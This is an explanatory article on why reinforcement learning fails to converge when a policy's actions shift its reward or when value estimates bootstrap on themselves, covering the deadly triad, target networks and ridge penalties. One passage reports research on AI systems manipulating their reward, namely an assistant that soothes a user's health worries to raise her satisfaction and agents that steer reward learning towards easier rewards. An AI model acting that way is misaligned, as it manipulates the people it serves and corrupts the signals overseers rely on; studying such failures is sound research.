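# Stabilising reinforcement learning when a policy's own actions shift the reward it receives

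## How can a learner change its own reward, and why does that matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. Researchers used it to build programs that beat leading human players at Go and poker, and companies use it to tune recommender systems and train the language models behind chatbots.

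The standard theory assumes that whatever produces the reward stays the same while the system learns. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, lists cases where it does not. A recommender can change the behaviour of the people it serves, a traffic-routing system changes where congestion occurs, and opponents in a game adjust to the player who is learning to beat them. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also criticises most of the field for assuming that the source of reward is fixed.

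A learner can also disturb its own training without affecting its environment, because many algorithms train a prediction towards a target that they compute partly from that same prediction. This feedback loop and the one through the reward can each prevent training from converging, but they have different causes and remedies.

### A recommender with two kinds of article

As an example, a news site's recommender might pick one article at a time for a reader, either a long report or a light item. The reader is either attentive or restless. This condition is the *state*, the information about the situation that the recommender can use to choose. The *actions* are showing a report or a light item. The *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. In this example, that number is the average share of the article that the reader finishes, and the figures are invented.

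| Reader's state | Long report | Light item |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Restless | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A report leaves the reader attentive for the next choice, and a light item leaves the reader restless. The *policy* is the rule the recommender uses to choose, usually a probability distribution over the actions in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to show an attentive reader a light item 30 per cent of the time. The states, actions, rewards and the rule for moving from one state to the next form a Markov decision process.

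The last part of the problem is the *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A reward one step away counts γ times its face value, and a reward two steps away counts γ² times. Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. A γ of 0.9 therefore describes a reader who stays for ten articles on average, and a γ of 0.5 describes one who stays for two.

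The choice of γ can change which policy is best. With an attentive reader and γ = 0.9, a reports-only policy earns 0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. A policy of only light items earns 0.8 once and 0.5 at every later step, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, so reports are better. With the same reader and reward function but γ = 0.5, the totals are 1.2 for reports and 1.3 for light items, so light items are better.

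Those totals are called values. A real recommender starts with neither the values nor the table, so it has to learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the total future reward from a state or an action.

### Where the learner enters its own training signal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the recommender's choices affect the reward it receives. Showing a light item now makes the reader restless at the next step, and a restless reader finishes less of everything. But the four numbers in the table stay the same whatever the policy, so an attentive reader always finishes 60 per cent of a report. This is what it means for the environment to be static, and it gives the problem a definite answer. Murphy notes that every finite problem of this kind has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness.

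*Bootstrapping* leaves the table fixed and puts the learner's own estimate into the training target. The recommender could learn the value of an attentive reader by waiting until the reader leaves and adding up the discounted rewards, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. This is slow, and the totals vary a lot between visits. The usual alternative, temporal-difference learning, updates the estimate after every article. Suppose the policy shows only reports and the current value estimate for an attentive reader is 4. The recommender shows a report, receives 0.6, and finds the reader still attentive. The new target is the reward received plus the discounted old estimate, or 0.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. Murphy describes a network trained this way as "chasing its own tail". Once the estimate reaches 4.2, the target rises to 0.6 + 0.9 × 4.2 = 4.38.

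In this small case, the estimate converges to the true value of 6, and each full update removes a tenth of the remaining error. It can diverge when a neural network replaces the table and the data come from a different policy. Combined with bootstrapping, which means updating an estimate from other estimates, these conditions are known as the deadly triad. Even then, the correct value stays at 6, because the formula returns 6 when given 6, and the reader does not contribute to the instability.

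*Reflexive feedback* is different in kind because the reward function itself changes with the policy. Suppose that people who see mostly light items lose patience with long ones. An attentive reader might finish 60 per cent of a report when light items make up a third of the feed, but 40 per cent when they make up two thirds. The state and action are the same in both cases, but the reward differs because the policy differs. Even a perfect value estimate would be correct only for the reward function that the current policy produces, so the next improvement to the policy would make it out of date. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) marks this dependence by writing the reward function as r_π, where π is the policy, and adding the same subscript to the rule for how states follow one another.

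Adding the reader's patience to the state can make the problem ordinary again: the table gains some rows, and its entries stop moving. This sometimes works if the designers can observe what changes and train over a horizon long enough to see it change, but often they can do neither. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) raises a further difficulty for cases where a person's standards of judgement change. Adding those standards to the state does not settle whether the system should satisfy the person as they were before its influence or as they are afterwards. Whether feedback is ordinary or reflexive therefore depends partly on how someone chose to model the problem. For stability, the practical test is whether the algorithm optimises against a reward function that its next policy will alter.

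Reflexive feedback has several sources:

- The environment can adapt: Mandal and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that changes how pedestrians and other cars behave, so that it ends up in traffic its designers never had in mind.
- Opponents can learn: a poker program that bluffs more often teaches the other players to call more often, and bluffing then pays less.
- A model can judge itself: when a language model grades its own answers and trains on the grades, each update changes the grader along with the writer.
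- People can change with what they see, and so can reward models, the networks that engineers train to predict people's ratings, once the engineers refit them to fresh ratings of the policy's output.

When a learner changes its reward by influencing a person, failure to settle is only part of the worry. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health does this better than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up content with her fast food. The measured reward rose without oscillating, but Alice might have been appalled by this outcome when she first asked for help.

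*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally analyses the general problem of agents that learn their reward function while optimising it. Such an agent can push the learning process towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, refuse to learn, or take decisions that are worse than an available alternative under every relevant reward function. These results show what can happen in a formal model, but leave open how often it happens in deployed systems. The paper also defines unriggability, the property that an agent cannot direct the learning process towards an easier reward function.

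### Fixed points and contractions

Whether a loop settles depends on what happens when the same function is applied repeatedly. A *fixed point* of a function is an input that the function returns unchanged, as 6 was in the value example.

Let the news site retrain its recommender every month. Write x for the share of light items this month and f(x) for the share that retraining selects next month, after readers have reacted. Suppose f(x) = 0.4 + 0.5(x − 0.4). The fixed point is 0.4, the slope is 0.5, and a site that starts at 0.8 goes

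0.8 → 0.6 → 0.5 → 0.45 → 0.425 → …

with the distance to 0.4 halving each month. Now suppose readers tire quickly of whatever they have just had a lot of, so that f(x) = 0.4 − 2(x − 0.4). The fixed point is still 0.4 but the slope is −2, and a start only one percentage point away gives

0.41 → 0.38 → 0.44 → 0.32 → 0.56 → 0.08 → …

Each month, the share overshoots the fixed point in the opposite direction, by twice the previous error. The next value would be 1.04, but a share can't exceed 1, so the site shows only light items one month and none the next, and keeps alternating. Retraining never reaches the fixed point, even though one exists.

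A *contraction* is a function f that brings any two inputs closer together by at least a constant factor, meaning that some k below 1 satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ k|x − y| for every x and y. For a straight line, k is the absolute value of the slope. The Banach fixed-point theorem (1922) guarantees that a contraction on a space with no gaps, such as the number line, has exactly one fixed point and that applying the function repeatedly converges to that point from any start.

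Smaller steps can stabilise the oscillating site. If it moves only a quarter of the way from x to f(x) each month, the damped update has a slope of 0.25, so the site goes from 0.6 to 0.45, 0.4125 and about 0.403. If the slope of f were +2, however, readers' reactions would push the site further from the fixed point in the direction it had already moved, and smaller steps would only slow that movement.

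Murphy shows that bootstrapping is a contraction in value iteration, a method that recomputes every state's value from the current estimates for the states that can follow. Each round multiplies the largest error by the discount factor γ or less, so with γ = 0.9, at most about half a per cent of the original error remains after fifty rounds. The guarantee assumes a separate table entry for each state, and it may fail when a network approximates the values.

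Reflexive feedback has no such built-in constant. How strongly the loop converges or diverges depends on how sharply readers, drivers or opponents react, which a designer has to measure or assume. Mandal calls the usual assumptions about smooth reactions hard to verify, and points out that other players' best responses often change abruptly.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Limiting a policy's movement requires a way to measure it, and the usual choice is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

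KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

If a bent coin P lands heads 90 per cent of the time and Q is a fair coin, then KL(P ‖ Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats. Someone who watches the bent coin without knowing which coin it is gains an average of 0.37 nats of evidence per flip that it is P. Ten flips give about 3.7 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 40 to 1.

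Swapping the coins changes the answer. KL(Q ‖ P) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. Because the order of the arguments matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if P gives some chance to an outcome that Q rules out, as when P is a fair coin and Q has two heads.

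In a given state, a policy that chooses between two actions is like a weighted coin. If last month's recommender showed an attentive reader light items half the time and this month's shows them nine times in ten, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37 nats in that state. Averaging this divergence over the states that the new policy visits gives one figure for the whole policy.

The two main stabilisers each steady one part of these loops. A *target network* is a frozen or slowly updated copy of the network that produces the value estimates. Training targets are computed from this copy, so they stay steady while the estimates catch up. A *KL penalty* keeps the policy near a chosen *reference policy* by subtracting β times the KL divergence between the two from the training objective. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

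## When do value estimates that feed on themselves diverge?

Bootstrapping was harmless for the recommender because its table held a separate entry for each state. Most real problems have too many states for a table, so the learner uses *function approximation*, computing every state's value from a smaller set of shared, adjustable numbers called weights. Changing a weight to correct one state's value also changes the values of other states, possibly including the state whose value was used to compute the target.

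Temporal-difference learning still moves the estimate v(s) towards the target r + γv(s′), where r is the reward and s′ the next state, but it now does so by changing the weights w:

Δw = α [ r + γv(s′) − v(s) ] ∇v(s).

Here α is a small step size, and the gradient ∇v(s) is the rate at which v(s) changes with each weight. The rule moves v(s) towards the target as if the target were fixed, although the target includes v(s′), which depends on the same weights.

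### Two states and one weight

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996) showed in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* that this kind of learning can diverge even with only two states. In their example, state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of zero. A single number, called a feature, describes each state, and it is 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. The value estimate is a weight w times the feature, which gives w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. Setting w = 0 makes both estimates exactly right, so the approximation can represent the true values.

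Suppose the learner updates only state 1. The estimate is w, the target is γ × 2w and the gradient is 1, so

Δw = α(2γ − 1)w.

If γ is above 1/2, the bracket is positive and any nonzero weight moves away from zero. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and a weight that starts at 1 reaches about 2,200 after a hundred updates. Raising the estimate for state 1 by one unit raises its target by 1.8 units, so each update towards the target widens the gap between the two.

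Updates to state 2, by contrast, always shrink the weight. The estimate there is 2w, the target is 2γw and the gradient is 2, so Δw = −4α(1 − γ)w. If the learner updates both states equally often, the two changes add up to α(6γ − 5)w, and the weight diverges when γ is above 5/6. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy instead refit the weight to both targets by least squares in every round. This multiplies w by 6γ/5, so the threshold is the same.

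Updates to state 2 correct the weight less as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, an update to state 1 pushes the weight outwards by 0.98αw and an update to state 2 pulls it back by only 0.04αw. For the weight to shrink, the learner must update state 2 more than 24.5 times as often as state 1. At γ = 0.9, anything more than twice as often is enough. Discount factors close to 1, which make divergence harder to prevent, are the most common in practice.

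### Why it matters where the data come from

A learner that updates each state as the process visits it will update the two states in proportions that keep learning stable. The process never leaves state 2 once it enters, so in an endless run the learner updates state 1 once and state 2 at every later step. Even if each run has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, with the next run starting in state 1, the learner spends an average of 99 steps per run in state 2 at γ = 0.99, about four times what stability requires. *On-policy learning* means learning about a policy from data that the same policy produces. In *off-policy learning* the data come from some other distribution, such as logs of an older policy, and nothing guarantees that the proportions will keep learning stable.

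The same reasoning works for any number of states and weights as long as the approximation is linear, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of features. Let Φ be the matrix with one row of features per state, P the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, and D the diagonal matrix holding each state's share of the updates. The average update is then

Δw = α(b − Aw), with A = Φᵀ D (I − γP) Φ,

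where I is the identity matrix and b collects the rewards, which have no effect on stability. With small steps, the weights converge if every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, and they grow without bound from almost any start if some eigenvalue has a negative one. In the two-state example A is a single number, d₁(1 − 2γ) + 4d₂(1 − γ), where d₁ and d₂ are the two shares. Setting it to zero gives the thresholds above.

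On-policy data always satisfy this condition. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear temporal-difference learning then converges with probability 1, provided that no feature is a linear combination of the others and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Suppose we measure the size of a set of values by their mean square over the states that the policy visits. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, and averaging never raises a mean square, so replacing each state's value with the average value of its successors cannot increase the size. Discounting then shrinks the result by a factor of γ. The part of the target that comes from the learner's own estimates is therefore always smaller than the estimates themselves, so the correction outweighs it. This fails in the example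 with updates only to state 1, where the squared value is w² at the updated state but 4w² at its successor.

No amount of deviation from the policy's own sampling distribution is safe for every problem. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, for any other distribution, some process and some set of features make learning diverge. A particular problem may tolerate some deviation, but the two-state example at γ = 0.99 tolerates little, since state 1 can receive only a little under 4 per cent of the updates before learning diverges.

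Value estimates that converge can still be inaccurate. With one-step targets, the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, or a hundred times that error at γ = 0.99.

### Taking away one ingredient

Value estimates can diverge when an algorithm combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) credits the name of this combination, the deadly triad, to a textbook by Sutton and Barto. For a fixed policy and a linear approximation, removing any one of the three restores stability.

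Without function approximation, each state has its own table entry, and updating one entry doesn't change the others. If the learner updates only state 1, its value moves towards γ times the table's entry for state 2 and stops there. That value may be wrong, because the learner never corrected the entry for state 2, but it cannot diverge. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that tabular updates need no particular distribution of states to be stable, and that this advantage disappears once states share weights.

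Without bootstrapping, the learner uses Monte Carlo estimation, which is ordinary regression on complete returns. A then reduces to ΦᵀDΦ, whose eigenvalues are positive for any mix of data that covers all the states. In the two-state example, the target is always zero and every update shrinks w.

*Multi-step returns* fall between one-step bootstrapping and no bootstrapping. They add up n actual rewards before using an estimate, which changes γ to γⁿ in the stability condition. At γ = 0.99, n must be at least 19 for stability if the learner updates both states equally often, and at least 69 if it updates only state 1.

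Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that the third removal, going back to on-policy data, prevents divergence when the approximator is linear. They also constructed a process and a smooth nonlinear approximator for which on-policy learning diverges. They called the approximator somewhat contrived and left open whether the same could happen with a standard neural network.

Baird's counterexample, published in 1995, shows that adding weights does not guarantee convergence. Six states form a star: each of the five outer states leads to the centre, the centre leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. Each outer state i has the value w₀ + 2wᵢ, and the centre has the value 2w₀ + w₆. These seven weights can represent any set of values for the six states, but if the learner updates all six equally often, the estimates grow without bound once γ is above 14/15. This happens because corrections to the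 five outer states raise the centre's value, through the shared weight w₀, faster than the centre's own updates lower it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the approximation in this example is only linear, so the instability does not require a neural network.

Some algorithms have better guarantees, such as gradient temporal-difference methods, which train a second set of weights to correct the direction of the update and are stable with off-policy data. In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues noted that most such methods had not been extended to nonlinear approximators and that few practitioners used them. *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (2026) analyses methods that train a policy and its value estimates together, but leaves function approximation to future work because of the triad. Adding a gradient correction would mean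 analysing three interacting sets of quantities, and the existing proof handles only two. The triad also limits work with fixed logs, where nobody can collect better-proportioned data. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, counts it among the obstacles to inferring people's preferences from records of their choices.

### When the policy follows the estimates

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the learner estimated its value. To improve the policy, a learner usually estimates the value of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. An *ε-greedy* policy does this except that, with a small probability ε, it picks an action at random so that it keeps trying the alternatives. Sarsa, a standard algorithm, bootstraps from the estimated value of the action the policy takes next. Q-learning bootstraps from the highest estimate among the next actions, whether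 or not the policy takes that action, which makes it off-policy.

With either algorithm, each update changes the estimates, the estimates change the policy, and the policy changes the data for the next update. The reward function stays the same, so this loop can occur even in a static environment.

Suppose a recommender has a single weight w, and shows light items when w is above 0.5 and shows reports when it is below. Data about light items pull w towards 0.3, and data about reports pull it towards 0.7. If the learner fits w fully before each policy change, w keeps alternating between 0.3 and 0.7. If it takes small steps, w settles at 0.5 while the policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this switching *policy oscillation*, and calls it *chattering* when the weights settle but the policy does not. It also reports that temporal-difference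 methods typically oscillate, often in problems with only a few states.

If we swap the two pulls, so that light items draw w towards 0.7 and reports draw it towards 0.3, the recommender sticks with whichever kind of article it starts with. *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) describes both patterns in Q-learning and Sarsa. Runs of the same algorithm can end at different policies, possibly including the worst one available. The paper treats learning as motion whose direction jumps wherever the greedy action changes. It allows a set of directions on each such boundary to determine where the weights can settle. In the first version of the example, the pulls at w = 0.5 are +0.2 and −0.2, and they cancel if the policy spends half its time on each side.

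Estimates that oscillate in this way do not necessarily grow without bound. *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) recounts Gordon's 2001 proof that the weights stay bounded in a version of Sarsa that holds its policy fixed during each episode. A finite problem has finitely many ε-greedy policies, so the weights eventually move among the values of those policies. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns, however, that the policies in the cycle may all be bad and that there is often no way to check. Even learners that converge reliably can reach policies that are arbitrarily far from optimal, as some do in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020). Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that this can happen without any diagnostic sign.

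Removing bootstrapping solves the problem for evaluation but not for control. The 2020 analysis found arbitrarily bad policies even when the learner used complete returns. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) went further and made the learning itself diverge. In its example, an agent starts at zero on a line and makes two moves. It is penalised for each move and for finishing away from zero, so the best plan is to stay put. The policy was greedy with a little random noise, and the value functions were quadratic in the agent's position. With one-step bootstrapping, the weights left the neighbourhood of the optimum and ended in a permanent cycle. With complete returns, they also moved away from the optimum. For a fixed policy, learning from complete returns descends a fixed error surface, but a greedy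 policy changes with the weights, which changes the returns the weights are supposed to fit.

Fairbank and Alonso obtained these results by simulation, with parameters chosen to cause divergence, so they show that divergence is possible but not how often it occurs. The results are consistent with Gordon's proof, which requires a finite number of greedy policies. The actions in Fairbank and Alonso's problem can be any real number, which allows infinitely many.

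Exploration can make divergence worse. Wiering (2004) described an agent whose random actions keep it in the same state for a while. The agent keeps updating its estimates towards its highest action value, and those updates raise that value through shared weights.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to large neural networks. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) examines how updates to deep networks keep changing the greedy action. It gives reasons to doubt that classic oscillation is the cause, because oscillation arises when the approximator cannot represent the relevant value functions, and the networks in those experiments had ample capacity. In many cases the changes of action did not affect performance.

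### How often it happened on Atari games

By the mid-2010s, practice had moved ahead of this theory. The deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play many Atari video games with all three parts of the triad. It approximates values with a neural network, bootstraps after one step, and trains on stored experience from its own past policies, a technique called *experience replay*. To learn why it worked, Van Hasselt and colleagues varied each part and counted the failures.

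The researchers ran each of 336 settings three times on each of 57 games, for about 57,000 training runs in total. The settings combined four ways of computing the target, three return lengths, four network sizes, and several ways of choosing which stored experience to replay. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. The researchers counted any estimate beyond that limit as *soft divergence*.

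Soft divergence was common, but no run became unbounded by the lenient test of whether any estimate overflowed the computer's number format. Estimates often exceeded a million early in training, then usually fell back below 100. The two-state example behaves similarly if the learner can also adjust a second number u, so that the value is w times the feature plus u. The estimates at first seem to diverge, then converge to zero. A flexible approximator can apparently recover from errors that would make a single weight grow without limit, although nobody has proved this for neural networks in general.

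Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate at the next state as its target, showed soft divergence in 61 per cent of runs, partly because choosing the highest of several noisy estimates biases the target upwards. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, the higher estimate averages 0.5. *Double Q-learning* reduces this bias by choosing the next action with one network and taking its value from another. An "inverse" version, which still takes the value from the network in training, showed soft divergence in 33 per cent of runs. The two most stable rules take the value from a target network.

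The other ingredients had these effects, averaged over the remaining settings:

| Change | Target rule | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One-step to ten-step returns | Q-learning | 94% to 21% |
| Small to larger networks | Q-learning | 53% to 67% |
| Uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Q-learning | 52% to 77% |
| Uniform to strongly prioritised replay | Double Q-learning | 2% to 23% |

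Longer returns helped, as the theory predicts, and they helped more than the two-state example would suggest, since in that example even ten steps are too few to prevent divergence at this discount. Prioritised replay was expected to do harm because it favours experience with large errors, which moves the data further from the policy's own distribution, and it did.

Q-learning became less stable as networks grew, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis that larger networks would diverge less because they could keep states apart, as a table does. Double Q-learning's divergence rate stayed near 10 per cent at every size. The larger networks nonetheless played better. Across all settings, runs with unrealistic value estimates tended to score poorly, but some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly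 the right order.

These 2018 results come from small networks. Each run lasted 20 million frames, too short to reach the best scores of the time, so the results can't rule out instability later in training.

### Recent work on deep Q-learning

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, argue that overestimation alone cannot explain the remaining instability. One mechanism they describe is a control loop in individual decisions. Even if errors in the value estimates average out to zero, they reverse the ranking of two actions whenever the difference between the errors exceeds the true gap in value. The agent then acts differently and gathers different data. Another mechanism is reusing each piece of data many times, which lets a few weights grow out of proportion while most barely change,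 and leaves the network less able to learn new targets.

They also describe a feedback loop. When an action earns a positive reward, the update raises the estimate for that action in similar-looking states, including the next one. The next target is then more likely to use the estimate for that same action, which has just risen. In the Atari game *Alien*, which has 18 actions, Chen and colleagues counted how often the next action with the highest estimate matched the one just taken, and found far more matches than expected by chance. This suggests that the loop occurs but doesn't prove it, because in many games the best action does stay the same for several frames.

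If the network replays one such transition over and over and treats the two states as equivalent, the estimate rises to r/(1 − γ) and stops. With a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, that ceiling is 100, exactly the threshold for soft divergence, so this idealised case cannot explain estimates in the millions. Overestimation alone cannot explain them either, because as long as every estimate is at most 100, every target is at most 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An estimate can exceed 100 only if an update pushes some state's value above all of the targets, as each update to state 1 does to state 2 when they share a weight.

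## Does freezing a copy of the value network prevent divergence?

*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that computing the targets from a frozen copy of the value network stops each update from shifting the estimate and its target together. DQN used such a copy, called a target network, to guard against this feedback. The most stable target rules in van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari runs also used one.

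Freezing a copy of the value network slows some kinds of divergence but does not stop them. Every proof of convergence with off-policy data also needs some further condition or another change to the algorithm.

### How the copy enters the algorithm

With a target network, Q-learning runs as follows:

1. Make two identical copies of the value network. Call the weights of the one in training w and the weights of the target network w̄.
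2. Act in the environment and store each transition: the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′.
3. Draw a batch of stored transitions and compute a target for each one, r + γ max Q(s′, a′; w̄), where the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. If the episode ended at s′, the target is just r.
4. Take one gradient step on w to bring Q(s, a; w) closer to the targets, leaving w̄ alone.
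5. After every k gradient steps, copy w into w̄. Return to step 2.

Many later algorithms replace the periodic copy with a slow average. After every gradient step, they set w̄ to (1 − τ)w̄ + τw for a small τ. With τ = 0.01, the target network would cover half the distance to w in 69 steps if w stayed constant.

The frozen copy adds little overhead. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), which copies the weights every 100 updates, reports that the copy requires memory for one more set of weights and one extra pass through the network per batch. The copy isn't needed after training.

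While w̄ is frozen, the targets are fixed numbers and step 4 is ordinary regression. This regression cannot diverge if the approximation is linear and the step size is small enough. Any instability must therefore come from the sequence of copies, so stability depends on whether each w̄ is closer to the right answer than the one before.

### The two-state example with a frozen weight

In the two-state example, where the estimates are w and 2w, freezing sets both targets to 2γw̄. If the learner updates the states equally often, the regression minimises

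(w − 2γw̄)² + (2w − 2γw̄)²,

which is the least-squares refit that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy analysed. Each copying round therefore multiplies the weight by their factor of 6γ/5, or 1.188 at γ = 0.99. A weight that starts at 1 reaches about 5,500 after fifty rounds.

One weight cannot meet both targets, because state 1 requires w = 2γw̄ and state 2 requires w = γw̄. The best compromise is larger than the starting value w̄.

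Copying before the regression has finished doesn't help either. After k steps of size α, the factor is

6γ/5 + (1 − 5α)ᵏ (1 − 6γ/5),

which at γ = 0.99 lies between 1 and 1.188 for every k, as long as the steps are small. Freezing does slow the growth. With α = 0.01, a hundred updates without a target network multiply the weight by 2.55, while a hundred updates towards a frozen target multiply it by 1.19. Slow averaging has the same weakness, because w̄ keeps chasing a w that is almost 19 per cent larger.

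### When full fitting converges

Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, put ordinary temporal-difference learning, target networks and full regression into one formula. For a fixed policy and a linear approximation, all three repeat

w̄ ← w̄ + M(b − Aw̄),

where A and b are the matrix and vector that describe the average update. They differ only in M. A single temporal-difference step has M = αI. With k steps per copy,

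M = α [ I + (I − αC) + … + (I − αC)ᵏ⁻¹ ], with C = ΦᵀDΦ,

and as k grows, M approaches C⁻¹, which is the full regression. (This last step assumes that no feature is a linear combination of the others.)

M does not change the solution of Aw̄ = b. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise says that target networks change the path that learning takes but not the solution. With one weight, M is a positive number, so it cannot reverse a correction that moves the weight away from the solution. With several weights, M is a matrix that can change the direction of the correction, so freezing can make a divergent learner converge or a convergent one diverge. Wu and colleagues show that convergence of ordinary temporal-difference learning doesn't imply convergence of full fitting, or vice versa.

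Freezing a copy of the value network prevents divergence on Baird's star if the copy stays frozen long enough. Baird's star has more weights than states, so a full regression can match every target exactly. Each round of copying then acts like a round of value iteration on a table, which is a contraction. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson tested this in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023), with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The weights diverged when the copy was updated every 1, 5 or 10 steps, and converged when it stayed frozen for 500 steps or more.

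Their theory, which covers neural networks as well as linear approximations, explains the pattern. If full fitting is a contraction near the solution and the regression between copies is well behaved, then some finite k makes the whole procedure a contraction, even where ordinary temporal-difference learning diverges. Suppose full fitting shrinks errors to 85 per cent of their previous size, a single ordinary update can enlarge them by half, and each gradient step removes at least a tenth of the remaining fitting error. Their formula then gives k = 28. In the end, only noise from the random sampling of data keeps the weights moving, within a small region around the solution that shrinks with a smaller step size.

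The result holds only if the step sizes do not decay towards zero. If they do while k stays fixed, k steps hardly move w between copies, and the procedure becomes ordinary temporal-difference learning again. If full fitting is not a contraction, the analysis cannot establish convergence for any k. This is the case in the two-state example, where the factor of 1.188 is greater than 1.

For such cases, Fellows and colleagues propose a penalty that depends on the gap between w and w̄. The penalty disappears when the two agree, so it doesn't change the solution, and they prove that some setting of it always makes full fitting a contraction. In the two-state example, however, a simple penalty of η(w − w̄)² changes the factor to (6γ + η)/(5 + η), which is closer to 1 but never below it. Their full version adds a term that swaps the roles of the two networks. Here, this brings the factor below 1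 in size only at settings where the regression has a maximum instead of a minimum, so gradient steps move away from the solution.

Freezing the copy for longer isn't always safer. Wu and colleagues prove that when some features duplicate information in others, making more updates before refreshing the copy can cause divergence unless the learning rate is also lowered. They warn that this applies to methods like DQN, which rarely refresh the copy, particularly when the features are poor.

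### More weights than data

If full fitting is safe when the network can match every target, a larger network is one remedy. Che, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation*, study linear approximations with more weights than there are distinct state-action pairs in a fixed dataset. They prove that combining these extra weights with a target network gives convergence under a condition on how the approximation extrapolates. Neither is enough alone, as Baird's star shows for extra weights and the two-state example shows for a target network.

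The condition concerns next states that never appear as starting states in the dataset. The learner has to extrapolate their values from those of the states it trains on, and the condition requires that this extrapolation not amplify the values. Suppose the data contain only the transition from state 1 to state 2. The features make state 2's estimated value twice that of state 1, so each round multiplies the weight by 2γ, and adding useless extra weights does not change this. If the data also include transitions from state 2, and there are enough weights to fit both states, the learner doesn't need to extrapolate and the condition holds.

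Complete episodes also satisfy the condition, because every next state except the last is also a starting state. For episodes that the data cut short, Che and colleagues change how they treat the final states. They also reweight the recorded actions to match the policy being evaluated. With these changes, they consider the deadly triad fully resolved for this kind of data.

Their formula for how long to freeze the copy gives numbers close to those in the experiment on Baird's star. With six state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and gradient steps that each remove at least 1 per cent of the fitting error, freezing the copy for 617 steps is enough. With full coverage and accurate data about transitions, they show that the remaining error is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that the features allow, or 200 times at γ = 0.99. On Baird's star at γ = 0.95, their method converged faster than gradient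 temporal-difference learning.

The theorem is encouraging for large neural networks but doesn't cover them, because it assumes fixed features and a fixed dataset. A deep network changes its features as it learns, and a DQN keeps collecting data. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that Q-learning diverged more often with larger networks, which is a reason not to assume that the theorem's result extends to them.

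### Penalising large weights

A different approach is to change the regression until full fitting becomes a contraction. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, add a ridge penalty, which charges the learner η times the sum of the squared weights. In the two-state example, with ηw² added to the loss summed over both states, the factor becomes

6γ / (5 + η),

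so learning is stable at γ = 0.99 once η exceeds 0.94.

With zero rewards the penalty does no harm, because the correct weight is zero. If state 1 instead has a reward of −0.98 and state 2 a reward of 0.02, the true values at γ = 0.99 are 1 and 2, and w = 1 represents both exactly. But the penalised regression settles, if it settles at all, at w = −0.94/(η − 0.94).

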